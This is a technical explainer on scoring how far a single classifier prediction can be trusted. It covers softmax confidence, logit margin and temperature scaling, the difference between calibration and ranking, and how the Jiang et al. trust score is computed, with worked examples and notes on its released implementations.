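# Whether to trust a classifier's prediction on a given input: trust scores and softmax confidence

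## Background: what it means to trust one prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example skin lesions into benign and malignant. Its developers fit it to training data, which are inputs whose classes they already know. They then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on test data, which are labelled examples they kept out of the fitting. Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so someone who has to act on a single prediction also needs a reliability score, a number that comes with each prediction and should be higher when that prediction is more likely to be correct. The usual one is softmax confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it picks. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed an alternative, the trust score, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It compares how near the input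 lies to training examples of the predicted class and of the other classes.

One of the classifiers in that work shows why the average falls short when something depends on a single prediction. It is a VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, and it sorts the pictures of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. It labels 93.56% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and gets 644 wrong. If it labels a new picture "cat", we can't tell from that average whether the label is correct.

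The 93.56% accuracy doesn't show how the risk of error varies between pictures. Every picture might carry about the same risk. Or the network might get 99% of 9,000 easy test pictures right and only about 45% of the other 1,000. (This split is invented.) In that case, a user could reasonably rely on the label for an easy picture, but the label for a hard one would be more likely wrong than right.

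### Neighbours, and the best possible classifier

A classifier receives its input as a feature vector, a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its raw feature vector has 3,072 entries. A feature vector can also come from inside a neural network, where each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. Jiang and colleagues tried a layer with 512 activations and a version of it compressed to 20 numbers.

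When inputs are lists of numbers, we can measure the distance between any two of them. The simplest way is to square the difference in each entry, add up the squares and take the square root. The training examples at the smallest distance from a new input are its nearest neighbours, and the simplest nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest one. Whether inputs that are close together are also alike depends on the feature vector. Two photographs of the same cat, one against a white wall and one on a dark sofa, are far apart in raw pixels but may be close together in the features from a good network layer. Jiang and colleagues describe their score as a comparison with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier, and they found that the score's usefulness depends on which feature vector is used to measure distance.

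The other yardstick is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks, for every input x, the class y with the largest true probability P(y | x). Nobody can build it for a real task, because nobody has the true probabilities. It still makes mistakes, but no classifier that uses the same inputs makes them less often. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies its error rate, the Bayes error. With two classes, write η(x) for the probability that x belongs to class 1. The Bayes error is then the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). An input with η(x) = 1 adds nothing to the Bayes error, while an input with η(x) = 0.5 has a 50% chance of being misclassified whichever label the classifier picks.

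### Four things "trust" can mean

A person who asks whether to trust a prediction may want to know whether it is correct, whether it agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, or whether the input resembles the training data. They may also be asking whether the user is inclined to rely on the prediction. The answers to these questions differ more often than one might expect.

A correct prediction is not always the one the Bayes-optimal classifier would make. Suppose that among all patients whose lesion photographs give one particular feature vector, 60% have a benign lesion and 40% a malignant one. If we ignore that the two mistakes do very different amounts of harm, the best label is "benign", even though it is wrong for four patients in ten and the worse choice, "malignant", is right for those four. No score that depends only on the feature vector can separate the two groups, since all the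 patients have the same vector. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit. Their main theorem concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they write that it does not guarantee that the trust score can predict misclassification, only that it can predict when the classifier is making "an unreasonable decision".

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) offers evidence on how common such inputs are. It uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset with around 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. People gave more than one label to 64% of the pictures, and on 78% of those, eight different networks all gave the same label. Singh and Pakrashi take this as a warning about confident models, and it is one, but most of the disagreement among people is slight, so the 64% overstates how ambiguous the pictures are. On the 5,044 pictures where people split and the networks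 agreed, the label the networks shared was wrong 8 times. Ushio and colleagues add that the two sets of labels were collected differently. The original CIFAR-10 labels are largely based on the full-size images, while the CIFAR-10H volunteers saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to label. So on CIFAR-10 the best label is nearly always the correct one.

Singh and Pakrashi got a different result when they ran the same comparison on FER+, a set of face photographs in which up to ten people label the emotion in each image. People split on 72% of the 3,572 test images. Where people split and the networks agreed, most networks were wrong on 103 of 1,195 images. Where both split, most networks were wrong on 497 of 1,376, over a third. Some of those errors are surely due to the networks, but a better network would not remove all of them if it's impossible to tell from the photograph whether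 someone is sad or just has a neutral face.

When annotators disagree, whether a prediction is correct depends on which label it is compared with. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with one cluster of points where 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another. The usual practice is to keep only the majority label, and by that standard a classifier that always outputs the majority class is right on every point in the cluster. Compared with the label of a randomly chosen annotator, it is right 70% of the time. The choice of label also affects how reliable the classifier's confidence appears. When Tao and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a network's confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels,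 but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the annotators' own distribution.

Whether an input resembles the training data is a separate question from either of these. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. It may output one of its two labels with high confidence if the airplane has the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Measuring distance from the training data does not always expose such inputs. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A score based on how far each picture's features lay from the training data barely detected the dogs (0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), because the network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

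An unfamiliar input can also get the right label. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier for apes and bears that is given breeds of ape absent from its training data. It may well label them "ape", and a method for catching errors should not reject those correct predictions. They object that many researchers say they want to detect a classifier's errors but then test whether their scores detect distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. The two goals can favour different scores. On medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better than confidence-based scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting errors.

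In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See define human trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

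### A reviewer's objection

This last sense was the basis of an objection in the NeurIPS reviews of *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), where the first reviewer said the paper "abuses" the term. Citing Lee and See, the reviewer argued that trust should involve some notion of a human, a user or an agent, but the trust score involves none of these. The score can also take values in any range, so a user can't tell whether a given value is good. Converting the values to percentiles helps less than it seems to, because a prediction at the 90th percentile of trust scores does not have a 90% chance of being right. After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer still concluded, "I would caution against calling this trust." The other two reviewers did not raise this objection. One found the task well motivated, and the other thought the general direction clearly important.

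The reviewer has a good case about the word "trust". Jiang and colleagues mention showing the scores to users and sending doubtful decisions to a human operator, but their experiments include no users, so they give no evidence of how people would use the scores. A person's attitude is also only part of the decision to rely on something. According to *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most, people weigh that attitude against the risk they perceive before they form an intention to rely on anything.

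Still, the review that the objector cited gives the narrower use some support. Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by comparing a person's trust with what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The comparison requires an estimate of those capabilities, and a reliability score is an attempt at one for a single prediction. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it follows differences in capability. A user who knows only that a classifier is right 93.56% of the time has to trust every prediction equally, so that user's trust has no resolution. "Trust score" is therefore a tolerable name for a particular ratio of distances, as long as nobody reads it as a measurement of anyone's trust.

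### Calibration and ranking

The distinction between calibration and ranking causes a lot of confusion in this field. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 80% should be right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = t) = t for every value t that occurs. A score ranks well if predictions that are more likely to be correct get higher values, whatever those values are.

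A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every prediction and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 100 errors it makes in 1,000 predictions. A second classifier with the same accuracy might assign 99% confidence to 800 of its 1,000 predictions and 54% to the other 200. If it is also calibrated, it makes 8 errors in the first group and 92 in the second. A user with time to check 200 predictions by hand would catch 92 of the second classifier's 100 errors by checking the low-confidence group, but could expect to catch only about 20 of the first classifier's.

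The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose a classifier gives 60% confidence to every correct prediction and 55% to every incorrect one. These numbers are very poor estimates of the probability that a prediction is correct, but rejecting every prediction below a cut-off between them removes all the errors.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ordering. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if a score puts predictions in the right order, some increasing function will turn it into calibrated probabilities. Developers can estimate that function from labelled examples. But a rescaling that preserves order cannot correct a bad one. As *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out, a user would still accept the same predictions at any given acceptance rate. According to the paper, the ideal order ranks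 predictions by the probability that they are correct given the input. Even this order does not catch every error. The lesion photograph from earlier would get a value of 60% for "benign", and four of its ten patients would still have the wrong label.

Which property a user needs depends on how they use the number. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for any kind of filtering. A hospital that wants to send the least reliable fifth of predictions to a doctor can find the cut-off on labelled validation data, and it doesn't matter whether that cut-off is 0.7 or 300. But if a person reads the number as a probability, it needs to be an accurate one. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a radiologist who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis may scrutinise the scan less closely as a result.

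## Reading the classifier's own confidence

The last thing a neural network computes before it picks a class is a raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, ..., z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

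p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

We can compute several reliability scores from these numbers without running the network again. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.844. It is the softmax confidence from the background section, and some papers call it maximum class probability or softmax response. The logit margin, which some papers call RLog, is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 3 − 1 = 2. Entropy, the sum of −p_k ln p_k over the classes, measures how widely the probability is spread. Here it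 is 0.52. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and 1.10 if the three classes had equal shares. Low entropy means high confidence, so the reliability score is the negative entropy.

With two classes, all three scores rank predictions in the same order. With more classes they can disagree. For example, a picture with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and practically 0 has the same MSP as one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. By margin, the second prediction is more confident (1.10 against 0.41), because its top class is further ahead of the next. By entropy, where lower means more confident, the first is (0.67 against 0.95), because nearly all its probability is on two classes.

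### The baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a baseline for other error detectors. They trained classifiers on several kinds of data and measured how often a random correct test prediction had a higher MSP than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. They got 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100, and 82% on film reviews that a simple classifier sorted into positive and negative. A score closely related to entropy gave very similar results.

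The wrong predictions had an average probability of 86% for the digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the softmax probability is misleading when read in isolation. That may well be true, but these averages don't prove it, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have high confidence on its errors. The one in the background section gives 90% to every prediction, including the wrong ones.

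MSP has remained hard to beat on ordinary data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction deserves more trust if it stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On unaltered test data, their consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting errors in every family of models they tried. For one family, convolutional networks that they did not retrain, it also took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

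### The best possible score

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding between two hypotheses, to identify the best possible score for deciding which predictions to accept. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input x and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of x among the inputs the classifier gets right, which is roughly how common such inputs are in that group, and let p_w(x) be its density among the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The lemma implies that, among rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the one that accepts the fewest wrong predictions accepts a prediction when the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a cut-off.

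An invented example shows why. A classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are correct, on three kinds of picture:

| Pictures taken | Correct | Wrong | Share of all correct ÷ share of all wrong | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by day | 450 | 10 | 0.50 / 0.10 = 5 | 97.8% |
| at dusk | 270 | 30 | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1 | 90% |
| at night | 180 | 60 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 | 75% |

Suppose the user is willing to lose 180 correct predictions. Rejecting all the night pictures loses that many and leaves 40 errors among the accepted predictions. Rejecting two thirds of the dusk pictures also loses 180 correct predictions but leaves 80 errors. The night pictures have the lowest ratio of correct predictions to errors, so rejecting them removes the most errors for each correct prediction lost.

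A cut-off depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing function of the ratio works equally well. One such function is the chance that the prediction is correct. Write p for that chance given the input x, and π for the classifier's overall accuracy. Bayes' rule then gives

p / (1 − p) = [p_c(x) / p_w(x)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The left side is the odds that the prediction is correct. The last factor is the same for every input (0.9/0.1 = 9 in the example), so the odds rise and fall with the ratio. For the day pictures, the formula gives 5 × 9 = 45, which matches the 450 correct and 10 wrong predictions in the table. The odds also increase with p, so sorting inputs by p gives the same order as sorting them by the ratio. If MSP equals p for every input, no other score computed from the input can beat it.

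That condition is stronger than calibration, although Heng and Soh call it "calibrated". A classifier that gave 90% to every picture in the table would be calibrated, but the optimality result requires the right probability for each input separately.

The condition is stronger than it needs to be, because only the order of the scores matters. An MSP of 99.9% by day, 99% at dusk and 95% at night would be too high at all three times but would still rank the inputs optimally. The ranking would no longer be optimal if the network were more confident at night than at dusk. So we can't tell from a network's overconfidence alone whether another score could find more of its errors.

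The same argument covers the logit margin, at least approximately. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest. With two classes this is exactly the log-odds, log(MSP/(1 − MSP)), so the margin is optimal whenever MSP is. With more classes, the margin is the log-odds plus an extra term, which is small if the third and lower classes have very little probability compared with the runner-up. In the cat picture those classes have enough probability to make the extra term 0.31, which added to the log-odds of 1.69 gives the margin of 2. Because the extra term varies from input to input, MSP and the margin can rank inputs differently, and then they can't both be optimal.

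### Why training produces overconfidence

A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example if only 80% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence are right. Part of the cause is what training optimises. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that minimising the number of errors directly is computationally infeasible. Developers therefore minimise a substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, also called log-loss. For one training example, this loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For the picture with the logits 3, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.17 if it shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

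In principle, this loss favours accurate probabilities. In the lesion photograph example from the background section, 60% of the patients with one particular feature vector have a benign lesion. The average loss over those patients is lowest, at 0.67, if the network gives "benign" a probability of 60%. At 95%, it would be 1.23.

But a real training set rarely contains the same feature vector twice, let alone with different labels. A large network can often learn to classify nearly every training example correctly, and from then on it can keep lowering the loss just by making its logits larger. If the logits for the cat double from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, the predicted class stays the same, but the MSP rises from 0.844 to 0.980 and the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so scaling them up always lowers it further. The extra confidence is justified on the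 training pictures, where the predictions are right, but the larger logits also make the network more confident in its wrong predictions on new pictures.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also blame the exponential in the softmax function, which turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives an MSP of 88%, a difference of 4 gives 98% and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%.

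Developers can reduce overconfidence with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target below 100% for the true class. The target might be 90%, with the remaining 10% spread over all the other classes. This lowers average confidence, but it can also make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing. In all four, label smoothing lowered the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one, by six to nine percentage points. For one network, a WideResNet, the chance fell from 93.2% to 85.3%.

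*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends training without label smoothing, then correcting the confidence with temperature scaling. It also notes that networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident, which matters for finding errors.

### Temperature scaling and the order of predictions

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced it as a way to calibrate neural networks. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, which reduces overconfidence, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change.

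With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences either. The MSP is then 1/(1 + exp(−margin/T)), so a larger margin gives a larger MSP at any T. Many people believe the order stays the same for any number of classes. Kalita and Singh, for instance, write that temperature scaling improves calibration "without changing the ranking of MSP".

It is false for three or more classes. As a counterexample, let input A have the logits 1, 0 and −10, and input B the logits 1.5, 0 and 0.

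| | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 | Margin at T = 1 | Margin at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1 | 2 |
| Input B | 0.691 | 0.909 | 1.5 | 3 |

A has a higher MSP than B at a temperature of 1 but a lower one at 0.5. Halving the temperature doubles the margins, but B's margin is larger at both temperatures because dividing every margin by the same number can't change their order.

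To see where the flip comes from, write the MSP in terms of how far each of the other classes trails the winner:

MSP = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap/T) over all the other classes)

Input A has one rival class with a logit 1 below the winner's, and another so far below that it hardly matters. Input B has two rivals, each 1.5 below the winner. At a temperature of T = 1, B's two rivals together take more probability from the winner than A's single closer one, so A has the higher confidence. As T falls, the terms for larger gaps shrink faster, so the closest rival matters more and the number of rivals matters less. Below a temperature of about 0.72, B has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose order by confidence is A, B, C at a temperature of 1; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3.

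Researchers disagree about whether this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot, who derive the formula above, argue that two inputs have equal MSP only at isolated temperatures, so temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reverses every pair whose crossing point lies between those values. A and B, for example, cross only at 0.72, and this change reverses them. The number of reversed pairs depends on the network and has to be measured.

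Studies differ on how much temperature scaling helps a classifier's confidence rank its errors below its correct predictions. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration but barely improved this ranking. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of them. The ranking tended to improve when the fitted temperature was below 1 and to get worse when it was above 1. Overconfident networks need a temperature above 1, so calibrating them may make their errors slightly harder to find.

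Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show how large the effect can be. They measured ranking on a scale where 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate ImageNet network, plain MSP scored 0.440, and no cut-off on it could bring the error rate among the accepted pictures below 5%. The usual temperature scaling improved the score to 0.351, and choosing the temperature to optimize the ranking instead of the cross-entropy loss improved it to 0.196. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the three scores were 0.184, 0.185 and 0.184, so neither way of choosing the temperature helped.

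Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high confidences tended to rank their predictions well, while the ones that improved most with tuning had more moderate confidences, so overconfidence was not the main problem. The likely fault in the networks that improved most is that they give too much probability to unlikely classes, which adds up when there are 1,000 classes. Suppose the winning logit is 8 above each of the other 999. The MSP is only 0.749. If another picture's winning logit is just 1.2 above a single rival, with every other class far behind, its MSP is 0.769, so MSP ranks the close call above the clear win. At a temperature of 0.5 the figures are 0.9999 and 0.917, and the clear win ranks higher. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and similar techniques cause this pattern, which would fit the damage that label smoothing did on CIFAR-10, but they had not yet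 established the cause.

The logit margin avoids the problem because it uses only the top two logits. On EfficientNet-V2-XL it scored 0.194 without tuning, about as well as MSP with the best temperature. On VGG16, however, it scored 0.205, worse than plain MSP at 0.184, apparently because it discards some useful information in the lower classes. A developer therefore has to compare the scores on labelled examples from the task. Cattelan and Silva suggest always including plain MSP among the candidates, so that with enough examples the chosen score can't be worse than that baseline.

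## Computing the trust score

MSP, entropy and the logit margin depend on the classifier's logits. The trust score uses only the classifier's predicted class and a set of labelled examples, so a developer can compute it for a random forest or for a commercial system that outputs only a label. Jiang and colleagues first remove the most isolated examples of each class, then divide the input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class.

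### Removing isolated examples

The first algorithm runs on one class at a time. Let X be the n examples with a given label. The developer chooses a whole number k and a fraction α of examples to remove. Every example x in X then gets a radius:

r_k(x) = inf{r > 0 : |B(x, r) ∩ X| ≥ k}

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, the vertical bars denote the number of examples, and "inf" means "the smallest". r_k(x) is the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains k members of the class, so it is small when x has close neighbours. Since x is a member of X, it counts towards k, so with k = 1 every radius would be zero and the filter would do nothing. With k = 2 the radius is the distance to the nearest other example.

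The algorithm then finds a cut-off ε:

ε = inf{r > 0 : |{x ∈ X : r_k(x) > r}| ≤ αn}

The cut-off ε is the smallest radius that r_k(x) exceeds for no more than αn of the examples. The examples with r_k(x) ≤ ε stay and form the high-density set of the class. Each class has its own cut-off, so a class with thinly spread examples doesn't lose a larger fraction than a compact one.

### Dividing the distances

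For the second algorithm, write h(x) for the class that the classifier h predicts for an input x, and H(c) for the high-density set of a class c. The distance d(x, H(c)) runs from x to the closest member of that set. Among all the classes other than h(x), let h̃(x) be the one at the smallest distance. The trust score is

ξ(h, x) = d(x, H(h̃(x))) / d(x, H(h(x)))

If the score is above 1, the predicted class is the closest one, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the filtered examples would make the same prediction. If it is below 1, another class is closest, and the nearest-neighbour classifier would predict that class instead. At exactly 1, the two classes are equally far away. The score can't be negative and has no upper limit. A score of 3 means the nearest other class is three times as far away as the predicted class, and a score of 1/3 means the reverse, so it is probably better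 to plot the logarithms of trust scores, which puts these two scores at equal distances from 0.

In a small example with two features, class A has four points at the corners of a square and a stray point at (5,4), and class B has four points in another square. The input is (4,4), and the classifier predicts A.

| Example | Class | Radius with k = 2 | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | A | 1 | 5.657 |
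| (0,1) | A | 1 | 5 |
| (1,0) | A | 1 | 5 |
| (1,1) | A | 1 | 4.243 |
| (5,4) | A | 5 | 1 |
| (5,5) | B | 1 | 1.414 |
| (5,6) | B | 1 | 2.236 |
| (6,5) | B | 1 | 2.236 |
| (6,6) | B | 1 | 2.828 |

Without filtering, the nearest member of A is the stray, at a distance of 1, and the nearest member of B is (5,5), at 1.414. The trust score is 1.414/1 = 1.41, which supports the prediction.

We now filter with k = 2 and α = 20%. In class A, αn is 1, so one example may exceed the cut-off. This makes the cut-off 1, and we remove the stray because its radius is 5. We remove nothing from class B because all its radii are equal. The nearest remaining member of A is (1,1), so the score falls from above 1 to 1.414/4.243 = 0.33, which means the input is now closer to class B than to the predicted class A.

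Whether that is an improvement depends on whether (5,4) is labelled correctly. If it is a member of B that someone mislabelled as A, the filter has removed an error. But it could also be a genuine member of A, of a kind that appears only once in the training data, such as a rare form of a disease. In that case the filter has removed the most relevant example in the data. We can't tell from the geometry which case we are in.

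### The released programs compute something slightly different

The code that Google (2018) released with the work measures the distance to the second-nearest example of each class, not the nearest. In the worked example, this gives trust scores of 2.236/4.243 = 0.53 without filtering and 2.236/5 = 0.45 with it. Both are below 1 because a single stray example can't be both the nearest and the second-nearest.

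The code has no comment explaining this, but a plausible reason is that when a developer computes scores for the same examples that the program has stored, each example's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a Python library for a related method, warns that such scores are worthless unless the program first removes the example from the comparison set. Using the second-nearest example avoids this problem for the predicted class, but it also changes the other distance, which didn't have the problem.

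A widely available version in Alibi, a Python library from the company Seldon, also uses the second-nearest example by default. Its filter differs from the published one too. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore*, an example is not counted as its own neighbour, so a setting of 10 corresponds to k = 11 in the formula above. This offset hardly matters when each class has hundreds of examples. The choice between nearest and second-nearest matters more, and two people who report "the trust score" of the same prediction may have computed different numbers.

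### Settings and features

Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 in all their experiments. They chose α by cross-validation, testing negative powers of 2 (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) on parts of the training set that the score had not used. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, for example, they would flag the 10% of predictions with the lowest trust scores and pick the α that gave the most errors among them. They report that neither setting affected the results much. They skipped the filter on their four large image datasets, where filtering with a cross-validated α did no better than not filtering.

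Google's program and Alibi also leave the filter off by default. Deepchecks, a library for testing models, uses k = 10 and removes only 0.1% of examples. In practice, many trust scores are therefore plain ratios of nearest-neighbour distances.

The choice of features deserves more care than k or α because it determines every distance. Suppose a disease classifier uses age and weight, and the patient is 50 years old and weighs 70 kg. The nearest example of the predicted class is 52 years old and weighs 71 kg, and the nearest example of the other class is 80 years old and weighs 70.5 kg. With weight in kilograms, the distances are 2.24 and 30.0, and the trust score is 13.4. With weight in grams, the distances are 1,000 and 501, and the score falls to 0.50, because the differences in weight are now so large that age barely affects the distances.

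The usual remedy for features on different scales is to standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation page for the Alibi version, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable if the features have very different scales, and Deepchecks scales them automatically. Standardising makes the units irrelevant, but it also gives a useless feature as much weight as an informative one. Alibi lets the user replace Euclidean distance with another measure. Jiang and colleagues suggest other variations, such as the distance to the centre of each class, which would take much less computation but would treat every class as a single round cluster.

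For images, the developer also has to choose between raw pixels and the activations of a network layer. Jiang and colleagues tried the logits, the fully connected layer just before them, and that same layer reduced to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the data vary most. They saw little difference between the three. With other distance scores, the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cite a case in which one layer of a network separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), while another of its layers reached only 0.82. They also found that such distance scores can change a lot when the same network is retrained from a different random start. A developer who retrains a network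 should therefore recompute the stored features and recheck any threshold.

The last choice is which labelled examples to store. Jiang and colleagues allow either training or validation data. With raw features, the choice matters little except that it changes the number of examples. With a network's features, there is a reason to prefer held-out examples. Training pushes the activations of training examples towards the side of each class boundary that matches their labels, even for odd or mislabelled pictures that the network has memorised. It doesn't do this for new inputs, so the training examples may form tidier clusters than the inputs they are compared with. The Python library scio computes the score from separate calibration samples, but these are usually much fewer than the training examples, which makes all the nearest-neighbour distances larger and noisier.

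### Time and memory

Finding neighbours takes nearly all the computation. The filter finds the kth neighbour of every stored example, but only once. Each new input then needs one search per class. If the program compares each input with every stored example, scoring the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures against the 50,000 training pictures takes 500 million distance calculations. Filtering the ten classes of 5,000 pictures beforehand takes another 250 million.

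The program also has to store the examples for as long as the classifier is in use. At four bytes per number, the CIFAR-10 training set takes 614 MB as raw pixels, 102 MB as 512 activations per picture and 4 MB after reduction to 20 dimensions. Reducing the 512 activations to 20 dimensions also cuts the arithmetic per distance by a factor of about 26. MSP needs no stored examples and almost no extra time.

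Google's program and Alibi speed up the search with k-d trees, one for each class. A k-d tree splits the examples in two along one feature, then keeps splitting each half along other features until each group is small. The search can skip any group that is too far away to contain the nearest neighbour. This works well with a handful of features, but with hundreds the search can skip very little, because almost every group might contain the nearest neighbour. This is another reason to reduce the dimensions first.

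Exact search is feasible even on large datasets, though Jiang and colleagues suggest approximate search to save time. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, computed trust scores for ImageNet from the activations of the last layer before the logits. They skipped the filter and ran an exact search on GPUs with FAISS, a search library from Meta. That layer has 2,048 activations in their network, a ResNet50, so storing them for the roughly 1.28 million training images takes about 10 GB of memory.

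A developer can also store fewer examples. Weiss and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a closely related score. They first rewrote the original program to handle many inputs at once, which cut the running time by up to 97% without changing the results. They then kept only a sample of the training data, chosen at random or by one of two rules. One rule dropped near-copies of other examples, and the other kept the most typical examples of each class, much as the trust score's filter does. Sampling made the program substantially faster still and gave comparable results.

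### Duplicates, wrong labels and rare classes

If an input is an exact copy of a stored example of the predicted class, the denominator is zero. Google's program adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator, so a distance of 1.414 to the other class gives a score of about 1.4 trillion. The program uses the distance to the second-nearest example, so it takes two copies to make the distance zero. Scores this large don't harm a ranking, but a few of them make an average meaningless. If the copies belong to another class instead, the score is 0. If both classes contain copies, the program divides 0 by 10⁻¹² and returns 0, the worst possible score, although the distances are equal and 1 would be more sensible. Such ties are unlikely for photographs but common in tables with a few rounded measurements.

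The density filter removes a mislabelled example only if it is alone. Suppose class A in the worked example has a second stray at (5,3). With k = 2, each stray is now the other's neighbour, so both have a radius of 1, the filter keeps both, and the score is 1.41 again. In general, k wrong examples lying close together can keep one another from being filtered out. Annotators who repeatedly make the same mistake will produce this pattern.

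Google's program and Alibi offer a second filter, which looks at the labels of each example's nearest neighbours in the whole training set. Jiang and colleagues mention it but did not test it, and neither version works well. Google's version compares its cut-off with the share of every class among the neighbours, and keeps an example if any share is high enough. With two classes, one of them always has a share of at least half, so the filter removes nothing at any α below 50%. Alibi's version fixes this by using only the largest share, but it ignores whether that share belongs to the example's own label. With k = 10, a mislabelled example surrounded by members of another class has nine neighbours that agree (the tenth is the example itself). The largest share is therefore 90%, and the filter removes the example only after all those in more mixed neighbourhoods. As a result, it mostly removes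 examples near the border between classes.

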